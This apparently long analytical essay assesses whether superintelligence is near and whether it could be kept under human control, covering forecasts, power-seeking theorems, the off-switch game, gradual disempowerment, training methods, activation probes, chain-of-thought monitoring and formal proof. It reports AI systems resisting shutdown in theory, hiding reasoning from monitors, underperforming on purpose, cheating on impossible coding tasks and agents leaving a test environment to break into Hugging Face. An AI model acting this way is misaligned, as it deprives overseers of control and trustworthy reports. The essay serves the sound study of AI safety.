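Forecasts differ by decades, partly because they predict different things. The Forecasting Research Institute counts AI as AGI only if it does better than nine in ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute reports that its median expert gives an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100. If it does, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of prediction, expects it in 2047.

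Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, which was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. For automating every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two questions are nearly the same, and the 69-year difference suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

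The AI Futures Project is at the other end of the range. In its scenario *AI 2027* (2025), AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence follows around the end of that year. The project considered 2027 close to the most likely single year, though its members' median dates were somewhat later. Wang made a more sweeping claim in a November 2026 post, writing, as Common Dreams reported, that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human ability. His claim that superintelligence "is arriving" is hard to check against events. He runs a laboratory that is trying to build superintelligence, so he has better information than most people but also more reason to exaggerate. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein responded to such claims just as flatly, saying that there was no risk of superintelligence coming.

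Forecasts that put superintelligence far off deserve some suspicion, because the Forecasting Research Institute itself says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Forecasts that put it soon mostly assume that automating AI research leads quickly to everything else, which is the least tested step. On the evidence so far, superintelligence within five years looks possible but far from established, and nobody knows enough to be confident of an early or a late date. How quickly businesses and hospitals would adopt such a system is a separate question.

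### How much the argument needs a short timeline

Premises 2 and 3 don't specify a date, and a machine that nobody can control would be as dangerous in 2047 as in 2028. The date matters mainly because it determines how much time there is for research on control. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 can easily believe that nobody will solve the control problem by then. Someone who expects it in 2047 and still predicts a loss of control has to believe that two decades of work, with much better AI to help, will not be enough, or that developers will waste the time.

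How quickly AI improves matters separately from when superintelligence arrives. If e turns out to be positive, an intelligence explosion that begins in 2045 gives overseers as few months between generations as one that begins in 2028. The later start would help only if someone had used the extra years to prepare. If e is negative, superintelligence might arrive fairly early but gradually enough for people to examine each system before building the next.

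There is a case for preparing even if a short timeline is unlikely. Li and colleagues use a model to calculate how early a response has to begin. When each improvement doubles capability and the next doubling is expected to take 4.5 months, a response that needs a year to organize comes too late in 14% of cases. That figure applies only if an explosion is already under way, and it could be badly wrong. But laws, inspections and treaties usually take much longer than a year, so someone who thinks an explosion before 2030 is unlikely could still reasonably want work on them to start now.

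Justifying an immediate halt to development requires more than this. If LeCun is right about language models, and it takes decades to find something better, a halt today would give up useful technology to gain time that people would have had anyway. Tegmark's case for urgency therefore requires "may" in premise 1 to mean a substantial chance within years. The trends and the Riemann proof make that chance hard to dismiss, but given the lack of acceleration inside the companies, superintelligence within years is not the obvious forecast.

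## Whether a much more capable system could stay under human control

Premise 2 is that a system far more capable than people will not stay under their control unless someone has secured that control beforehand. Some defenders of the premise expect the system to have aims that conflict with ours, and to win. Others think people would lose control even of a system that did everything they asked, because they would be too slow and understand too little to direct it. If developers could build obedient machines, that would answer only the first argument.

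### Why a machine might resist correction

A machine could come into conflict with its overseers without fearing death or enjoying power. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) recounts Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that a robot with no preference between life and death must still avoid death if dying would keep it from its goal. Russell, a co-author of the paper, gives the example of fetching coffee, which a robot can't do if it's dead.

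Other aims follow in the same way, since money, electricity and computers help with nearly any task. Keeping the same goal helps too. A machine that makes paper clips can predict that it will make fewer of them if its overseers give it another goal. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. He also claims that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (Russell, 2019) illustrates this with a self-driving car, which won't start refusing addresses divisible by 17 just because it becomes a better driver. If Bostrom is right on both counts, greater intelligence will make a machine better at getting resources and avoiding correction without giving it good aims.

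The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker and LeCun reject this picture. Russell quotes Pinker's complaint that stories of robots taking over project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and LeCun's view that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. They have a good case. People want status and territory because they descend from animals that competed for them, and a machine has no such ancestry. Even among people, the cleverest do not usually want to rule. Chess programs play far better than any human, and none has resisted being shut down.

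Russell replies that a machine will acquire such aims anyway, "as subgoals of any objective we do build in". He agrees that intelligence brings no instinct to dominate, but claims that the machine doesn't need one. But "any objective" is too broad. A machine that only has to answer one question by noon has little reason to influence what happens afterward, and a chess program's aims don't extend beyond the board. The worrying case is a machine that pursues an open-ended goal in the real world for a long time and has few other goals. LeCun and Pinker are right that nobody has to build such a machine. But companies want agents that can run projects for months, so leaving out the instinct to dominate isn't enough.

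### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to replace these intuitions with proofs. Their agent lives in a simple world with a finite number of states. Each state carries a reward, and the agent always acts so as to collect as much reward as possible. They define the power of a state s as

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

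V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s. R(s) is the reward for already being there, which is subtracted because the agent can no longer affect it. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to the future. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. E is the average over many possible sets of rewards. Power in this sense is the ability to achieve a range of goals. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down for good has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

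The theorems then establish how often seeking power is the best strategy. Suppose an agent can end up in four places, one of which is shutdown, and the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 are assigned to them in some order. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only six of the 24 possible orders. In the other 18, or three-quarters, an agent that cares about its long-run average reward will avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues proved that such an agent avoids shutdown in at least half of the orders in such cases, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised the figure to at least three-quarters for a toy world like this one. The share grows with the number of places the agent can end up. In the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one set of rewards in a million makes it best to die immediately.

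Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their agents act perfectly in finite worlds they can fully observe, which no real system does, but they expect the main conclusions to carry over. Designers also try to choose good rewards rather than random ones. The further claim that such agents would gather resources at everyone else's expense is a conjecture. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet understand formally when an agent that seeks power in their sense takes power away from others.

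Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that because of these gaps, the theorems can't support the conclusions people draw from them. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Getting from "power is useful" to catastrophe requires showing that a wide range of agents would want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it, which the theorems don't address.

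He also shows that the result depends heavily on how the modeller divides the world into states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of states in which the agent does nothing except count sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland has 97 states and the rest of the world has three, the count above puts the highest reward in Dreamland 97% of the time, which implies that most agents would choose to go there. One can object that a sensible agent would see the 97 states as much the same, but then the number of states is no guide to what it will do, which undermines the original result too.

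Thorstad's last objection is to the phrase "most reward functions". He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a mugger, but that doesn't mean he could easily have been one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates more ways to rearrange the values that would make him a criminal, but it doesn't make him any more dangerous. This seems right, and it means that "most reward functions" doesn't imply "probably".

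In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the argument on its own terms by supposing that a superintelligence has random desires. He finds that it would still lean towards certain choices, such as those that leave less to chance and those that preserve its present desires. But according to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering people need not keep an agent's options open, since it leaves fewer agents to deal with, and that nobody can derive dangerous power-seeking without assuming more about what the agent wants. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, challenges the idea that an agent would preserve its desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require it to keep its goals.

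One good reply, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), defends what the paper calls a kernel of truth in instrumental convergence, in a more general form than the theorems, though not the whole argument for catastrophe. A more important reply is that training, rather than chance, could produce the bad aims. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that seeking power often produces useful results, which developers reward. For instance, an agent that takes extra computing time finishes more tasks. If its developers penalize it whenever they notice this, they may teach it to hide what it takes.

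Thorstad doubts that modern systems would go so badly wrong, because they understand what people mean. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is good evidence that GPT-4o understood the problem, but weaker evidence of how a system trained to get results would act. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) warned that language models might express a desire for power merely because their training data contains similar text. They might express a desire to behave well for the same reason.

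Thorstad also demands more proof than the case for worry needs. He disputes the claim that a wide range of agents would seek catastrophic power, but if one system is far ahead of everyone and runs in thousands of copies, that system's aims are the ones that matter. Banks have vaults because a few people would rob them, even though most never would. Similarly, the theorems leave enough of a chance that a superintelligence would turn on its makers to make building one with nothing in place to stop it reckless, although they don't show that it probably would.

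### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell's proposal for machines that let people correct them rests on three principles. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) restates them: the machine's only objective is to realize human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. If people decide to stop such a machine, it learns from their decision that it was about to make a mistake.

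Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled the off-switch problem as a game. Suppose a machine has a plan to reorganize a hospital's operating schedule. The plan is worth 10 to the hospital's director if it is good and −10 if it is bad. The machine's goal is to get the director what she wants, and it estimates a 70% chance that the plan is good. It can carry out the plan at once, which is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the plan and leave the director free to press the off switch. If she always judges correctly, she will stop the plan only if it is bad, so this option is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 on average. Proposing the plan has the highest expected value, so the machine has no incentive to disable the switch.

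Now suppose the director sometimes makes mistakes, stopping good plans and approving bad ones at the same rate. Each percentage point of error reduces the value of asking by 0.1.

| Machine's confidence in the plan | Value of acting at once | Value of asking a perfect director | Error rate above which the machine stops asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 30% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

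In this example, the machine defers only while it thinks it is more likely than the director to be wrong. That is often what we want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But compared with a superintelligence, all of us may be like toddlers. A more capable machine has less reason to defer, so this protection weakens as people come to need it more.

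The machine may also be wrong about people. If the director errs 5% of the time but the machine believes she errs 40% of the time, then at 70% confidence it values asking her at 3 instead of the true 6.5, and goes ahead without her. Misunderstanding what she wants is worse. Suppose the machine is 99% sure of a plan that is in fact bad, and thinks she errs 2% of the time. It values acting at 9.8 and asking at 9.7, so it bypasses her, and the result is worth −10. Her objection would have corrected it, but a machine that is confident about her preferences will tend to treat her objections as mistakes.

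Designers can improve on this somewhat, because a machine that takes possible disasters into account is more willing to defer. If a bad plan would do 100 units of harm instead of 10, a machine that is 95% confident in its plan keeps asking unless it estimates that the director errs more than about a third of the time. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes the machine less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also note that in their game the off switch is the machine's only source of information. If it could learn about people in other ways, it might disable the switch, gather the information it needed, and then decide for itself.

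### Losing control of an obedient system

The simplest version of the off-switch game assumes that the person who can switch the system off knows whether its plan is good. Aguirre's *Control Inversion* considers what happens when she doesn't. He counts human control as meaningful only if people can understand what a system is doing, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He expects a superintelligence to resist control, and argues that control would be impossible or meaningless even if the system were perfectly aligned. He compares the humans in charge to a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the speed of her fast-growing company.

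At that ratio, the system does 50 days of work during one day of review, and nearly a year's worth during a week's holiday. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, suggests that superintelligent systems could run hundreds of times faster than people, so 50 is a modest figure. If the system makes one important decision every ten minutes of its own time, it makes 7,200 in one of our days. If the executive works for eight hours and spends ten minutes reviewing each decision, she gets through 48, fewer than 1%.

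She therefore has to rely on summaries, and only the system is fast enough to write them. Even an honest summary leaves out nearly everything, so by choosing what to include, the system largely decides what she will object to. If at five in the afternoon she finds a bad decision from nine that morning, the system has already built more than two weeks of work on it. She can order it to undo everything, but she has to ask it what else would break. After a few such days she will probably set only broad goals and approve whatever the system recommends. She keeps her formal power but seldom has a reason of her own to use it, so the system has come to "absorb power", in Aguirre's phrase, instead of granting it.

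But an obedient system would slow down if she told it to. She could make it stop every evening, or forbid it to do anything irreversible without a week's notice. She loses control to a faster system only if she accepts its speed, and Aguirre argues that competition would make her accept it, since a company that runs at human pace loses to one that doesn't. This part of the case for premise 2 therefore depends on premise 4. Speed is also mainly a problem when people don't understand the system. An ordinary computer carries out billions of steps while its programmer blinks, and this does little harm because the programmer understands the rules it follows. Aguirre accepts that people might control a superintelligence if they built it from software with mathematically proven behaviour and expanded its abilities gradually, but he thinks this would require almost the reverse of present practice.

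Whether the executive has lost control is debatable. She can still stop the system or replace it, but she can't correct an error she can't recognize. *What Success Might Look Like*, an online essay, presents much the same situation as a happy ending. Alice runs a superintelligence company whose work she can't understand, and a copy of the system looks after her and carries out her plans. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues instead that when a friendly system that knows better decides what will keep people happy and safe, the AI is in control. OpenAI has also warned that even perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control. Alice will be fine as long as the system stays loyal, but she would have no good way to tell if it stopped being loyal.

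### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming a single dominant system or an overwhelmed overseer. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without people. It is easy to overlook how much this dependence matters because it has always existed. Even tyrants who did terrible things to their subjects needed farmers, soldiers and clerks. A government that relies on taxes from its citizens' work needs those citizens to be reasonably healthy, educated and willing. If it relied on taxes from AI profits instead, it would need them much less.

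In the economy, the process could begin with ordinary business decisions. Companies can copy AI workers for the price of the hardware, and companies that insist on human oversight lose to competitors that don't. People stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which increases the need for AI workers. Consumer spending is now about 70% of US output, so most businesses have to care what people want. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while people's spending doubles. People would be twice as rich on average, but their spending would make up only 14% of the economy, and most businesses would make their money serving something other than consumers. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

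Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems would not be enough to stop people from losing their influence once they are no longer needed. One objection is that voters could tax the AI companies and share out the proceeds. They reply that the companies would use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. Oil states offer a rough precedent. Some neglect their citizens, but Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil, does not. That suggests people could keep their influence if they secured it while they were still needed.

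*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of this kind for assuming that technical progress continues without interruption. If progress stalled while businesses and armies still needed people for a third of the work, people would keep much of their bargaining power. The argument is strongest if AI can replace people almost completely, as premise 1 describes.

### Ministers, boards and patients

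People already direct experts who know far more than they do. Ministers command generals, boards appoint chief executives, and patients decide whether a surgeon may operate. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that a political party or a schoolteacher can be in control without the physical control that suits a nuclear power plant. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests that people may increasingly govern the conditions under which AI systems make decisions instead of reviewing every decision. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes giving AI systems duties like those of a professional adviser, including loyalty, openness and obtaining informed consent before important decisions.

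People can exercise control without understanding everything. A patient who refuses a knee operation has exercised control, even if she knows little anatomy. But she has a lot of help. She can ask an independent surgeon for a second opinion, and if she has the operation, she can tell within a few months whether her knee works. Other surgeons examined her surgeon before he was allowed to practise, and he can lose his licence or go to prison. He also has no influence over her bank, her newspaper or the police. With a superintelligence, the only second opinion at the same level would come from another AI, which might have the same faults. Some of the superintelligence's plans might take decades to show results, and it might also be advising the bank, the newspaper and the police. Informed consent would mean little if neither the person nor any independent adviser could understand the plan.

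The comparison also leaves out some advantages. Surgeons and chief executives have careers and interests of their own, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a machine has no inherent conflict with its user. In their view, conflict arises because nobody can specify the right objective for every situation in advance. Developers can also run a machine through the same decision a thousand times and look at its internal workings, which no board can do with a chief executive.

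Experts don't always stay under direction, either. Generals have overthrown the ministers they served, and *Precedents for the Unprecedented* argues from such history that a large strategic advantage can make formal checks irrelevant. Where control over experts works, it depends on licensing, audits, courts and rival experts. Societies took centuries to develop these checks, often after something had gone badly wrong. The comparison is therefore compatible with premise 2, which allows that people might control a superintelligence in a similar way if someone has first built the means to do so.

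## Why the control problem is treated as unsolved

Premise 3 is that nobody knows how to secure control over a system far more capable than people. Developers have several methods that make today's systems behave better, and some of these improved a great deal in 2026. Whether these methods could together solve the control problem depends on the standard a solution would have to meet.

### What a solution would have to show

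A developer would need good reason to believe that a system will stay correctable even when its overseers cannot check its work, when it can detect that they are testing it, and when its first serious failure may be irreversible.

Some tasks are easy to check. Experts agree, for example, on whether a proof is valid or a program runs. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls these tasks crisp and contrasts them with fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much larger one. On the hardest fuzzy tasks, human judgement goes wrong systematically and nobody notices at the time. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed without good evidence that an aether carried light waves. Overseers of a superintelligence would have to make judgements of this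 kind about much of what it did.

Testing has a different weakness, which is that a model may behave well only because it recognizes that it is being tested. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of how often six models wrote that they might be under evaluation. Depending on the model, this happened in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions OpenAI examined. A model might also suspect a test without writing it down.

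Physicists could correct their mistake about the aether by running more experiments. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers have no equally safe way to learn from error, because they would discover that they had wrongly trusted a dangerous system only after deploying it. Suppose a system passes 30,000 realistic tests without a serious failure. That rules out only failure rates above about one in 10,000 (with 95% confidence), so a system that does a million tasks a day could still fail 100 times a day. That may be tolerable for spreadsheet errors, but not for an irreversible escape. In September 2026, OpenAI similarly cautioned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its flagship model, that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

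Nobody can prove that a bridge will never fall, either, but it is reasonable to drive over one because engineers have a well-tested theory of why bridges stand and have learned from the ones that fell.

### Training on human feedback and written principles

The standard way to make a language model behave is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and developers train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Since people can't rate everything, developers also write down principles. Anthropic has a model criticize and revise its own answers against a written constitution, and OpenAI trains its models to reason about the company's policies before they answer.

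These methods work well enough to make AI products usable, and they are still improving. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. In one test, the success rate at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, or about 18 times fewer failures. But if each attempt has an independent 0.21% chance of working, an attacker who tries 500 times has a 65% chance of getting through at least once. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, object to human feedback in general on the same grounds, arguing that it makes bad behaviour rarer without removing it, so a determined adversary can look for what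 is left.

A more basic problem is that this kind of training rewards what people approve of, which is not always correct. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in a body of research, 80 of them obvious and 20 subtle. Reviewers catch 95% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so they catch 78 and miss 22. Now suppose training on their feedback eliminates the obvious errors and leaves the subtle ones. The reviewers then catch only two errors and miss 18, so the model looks nearly perfect to them. Bowkis and colleagues call this optimization pressure and warn that it may make errors harder to spot over time.

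Written principles make the standard explicit, but somebody still has to judge whether an answer meets it. If another model judges, it may have the same blind spots. Developers can check the results only where they know the right answer independently. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. The testers knew that no honest solution existed, so any apparent success was suspect. An overseer who doesn't know whether a task is possible can't use that check.

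### Reading what happens inside a model

Developers can inspect every number inside a neural network, but it is hard to work out what billions of numbers mean. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the parts of a network that represent particular facts or carry out particular steps. A technique that takes less work is the activation probe, a small program trained to recognize a pattern of internal activity. For example, researchers might record the network's activity while it makes true and false statements, and train a probe to tell the two apart.

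OpenAI now uses probes as the first layer of its monitoring, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Other models then review the reasoning and actions of a suspicious agent, and the system alerts a person if necessary. When OpenAI replayed its records of the July break-in at Hugging Face through this system, it raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents had left their test environment and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems. That would have given people time to intervene. But OpenAI was testing the system on an incident it already knew about, and the result doesn't show how much the probes contributed.

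A probe also needs examples to learn from. If a superintelligence deceived people in a new way, there would be no examples of it, and a probe trained on cruder lies might miss it. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that interpretability would be used to guarantee that models are trustworthy, as well as to diagnose untrustworthy ones. No one has come close to such a guarantee for a frontier model. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which developers must explain their own work, including its design and behaviour, without AI assistance. But they don't expect anyone to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry generally understands, which is still limited.

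### Reading what a model writes down

Many models now reason in writing before they answer. Overseers can read this text, called the chain of thought, and look for a plan to cheat or do harm. The overseer is usually another model, because there is too much text for people to read. The method works best when a model has to write out its intermediate steps to solve a problem, as most people do with long division.

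*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended monitoring models' chains of thought in addition to using other methods, but warned that this lets some misbehaviour through and may be fragile. At first the method held up fairly well. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had trouble changing how they reasoned even when asked to, which suggested that they would also have trouble hiding a plan.

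Astra appeared six months later, and OpenAI reported that it was harder to monitor. It scored 60.9% on controlling its own reasoning, up from 16.1% for Sol, according to the trade publication Forkast. OpenAI also found Astra less likely to write down incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on a test without detection, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage without the company's monitors catching it. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages in innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

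These tests show what Astra can do when asked to hide, rather than what it tends to do. Its better alignment scores are evidence that it misbehaves less often. But monitoring exists to catch unnoticed failures of alignment training, so a model that behaves better still needs to be readable. Overseers also rely partly on monitoring to judge whether a model behaves better.

The decline probably isn't limited to Astra. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied two warning signs, how well a model can solve problems without writing anything down and how well it can control what it writes. Better base models and some new architectures improve the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can improve the second. They conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through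 their written reasoning, though they call both measures imperfect. According to the Russian edition of the business magazine Inc., models with more control over their reasoning were not better at evading monitors in some of the tests.

Astra reportedly uses a looped architecture, which passes information through the same layers several times before the model writes each piece of text, so more of the work is done without being written down. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. According to Inc., a smaller model that writes out long reasoning can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and is easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power.

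Letting a monitor read more of an agent's reasoning doesn't always help, either. Exame describes a simulation in which the AI Security Institute had the newer GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of them when it saw only the agent's actions, and 51% when it also read all the reasoning. The agent's explanations may have made its actions look innocent, but OpenAI's documentation gives neither an explanation nor the number of cases, so the result needs to be repeated. In 2025, Anthropic gave models hints about test answers and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the times it used one. In other experiments, though, reading the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone did not.

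Developers may be able to restore some of the monitorability that models have lost. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that carries information about their eventual output. This improved monitorability in all three models they tried whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that researchers had trained against a monitor. Rewarding a model for satisfying a particular monitor might only teach it to fool that monitor, and their method avoids doing so. It is less clear whether the method would work on a frontier model, or whether it would reveal why a model acts as well as what it is about to do.

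### Having AI do the alignment research

If people can't solve the control problem quickly enough, AI might do some of the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten familiar failures, including deception, flattery and power-seeking, and had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce them. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, testing ways to train a small model. They read the literature, wrote up each method before testing it, and learned from one another's results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on a single chip.

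To prevent easy tricks, Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five tests and combined the scores so that a method that failed to improve on even one test got a total of zero. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept another test hidden from the agents. On the hidden test, the agents' top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The improvement also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

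The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures that the researchers worked on. The comparison favors the agents, because each human idea was tried only once, while the winning automated method was the best of about 150. But the agents were also much cheaper, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a person.

The agents reduced all ten failures, but this does not mean they eliminated any. In comparison runs on flattery, the full system closed less than a third of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. Most of the target models were also far weaker than the agents training them, whereas controlling a superintelligence requires weaker agents to train a stronger model. Chen and colleagues began to test this by having Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, the early version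 reached an alignment score of 65%, close to the released model's 72%. However, it had already had some alignment training, and the capability gap between it and Sonnet 5 was tiny.

Agents can improve a score only if somebody has written a test that measures the right thing. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that failures nobody has seen yet have no tests. They caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score. None of the reported methods came from cheating, but these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

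Bowkis and colleagues consider what would happen if developers relied on such agents all the way to superintelligence. Each generation would help establish that the next is safe, and people would hand over more of the research each time. They argue that this could go badly wrong even if no agent deliberately sabotages anything, because the hardest step is combining the evidence into one judgement about safety.

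Suppose ten papers each conclude that the next system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance of all ten being wrong would be about one in ten million. But if all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption, that chance could be as high as 20%. AI agents with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions, and they can produce papers much faster than people can read them. They may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

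Scalable oversight is meant to help with the control problem by having weaker overseers supervise stronger systems, using protocols such as AI debate. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading laboratory using such a protocol in production, and Bowkis and colleagues think existing protocols can't yet combine evidence whose errors are related.

All this supports a moderate reading of premise 3. Developers know a lot that is useful, and careful ones could probably avoid many failures. But none has a method known to work when people can't tell good results from bad.

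### Shipping software with a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro want to replace this sort of evidence with mathematical proof. They build on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in his 1998 thesis. A supplier delivers a program together with a formal proof that it obeys certain rules, such as never opening a file without permission. The customer's computer checks the proof and runs the program only if every step is valid. The customer doesn't need to trust the supplier, because a correct checker rejects any invalid proof.

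Formal proof is attractive for controlling superintelligence because a proof can be extremely hard to find but easy to check. One checker that Tegmark and Omohundro mention has only 300 lines of code, so people can understand it completely. An AI far cleverer than its overseers could write both the program and the proof, as long as people wrote the rules and kept the AI away from the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro would build the same check into hardware, so that powerful chips would not run unproven code and a DNA synthesizer would not make unproven designs.

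The proposal looked more fanciful in 2023 than it does now. People had already built an operating-system kernel, seL4, and proved it correct, but only with enormous effort. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to soon make proofs much easier to produce, and the 17 million lines of machine-checked proof behind the Riemann result suggest that they were right about that.

They also need a program to prove things about. They doubt that anyone can verify a large neural network directly, so they want AI to extract what the network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Nobody has done this for a frontier model. They admit that a system may need to be an AGI before it can turn all its own knowledge into code, which some researchers would consider too late. They have more hope for a separate AI that studies the network from outside.

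The best-known objection is that some safety rules can't be written exactly. A programmer can write an exact rule that forbids a DNA synthesizer from making any sequence on a list, but not one that forbids it from making anything that might start an epidemic, because whether a new sequence is dangerous depends on biology that nobody fully understands. A proof about the physical world is a proof about somebody's description of it. *On Controllability of AI* quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who notes that even a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories.

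Tegmark and Omohundro reply that people should start with rules they can write. A rule that nobody may enter a computer without valid credentials is fairly easy to state formally, and a proof that the computer enforces it would stop many attacks by people and AI. They would first secure nuclear weapons, biological laboratories and the chips that run AI. Even a neural network that nobody understands could be safer to use if it had to prove that each action it recommends obeys the rules.

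Locks are useful even if nobody can define burglary perfectly, but a system could get around a perfect lock by persuading someone with valid credentials to open it. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AGIs to be capable of persuasion, bribery and blackmail, so they want hardware to enforce the rules even against the people in charge. The rules then have to be good enough that nobody ever urgently needs to override them. Someone also has to ensure that the sensor readings are accurate and that no one has tampered with the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro list both as open problems.

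They go further and claim that proof is the only path to controllable AGI. They argue that computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a hostile AGI may find it. This is sound for a property that can be stated exactly about a finite machine, but human survival isn't such a property. Even for the machine alone, a memory of 300 bits has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms, so nobody could check them one by one, and a safe system may have no proof short enough to find. Proof may be the only way to get a guarantee, but people who would accept a very small risk could have other options.

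### Unsolved or unsolvable

Some researchers think the search for a solution is hopeless. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) bases its argument on the halting problem, the problem of deciding, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer this correctly in every case.

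No perfect harm checker, able to tell whether any given program will harm people, can exist. With such a checker, someone could take any program T and write a new program that runs T in isolation and then does something harmful if T stops. The new program would be harmful exactly when T stops, so the checker's verdict on it would show whether T stops. Being able to find this out for every T would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

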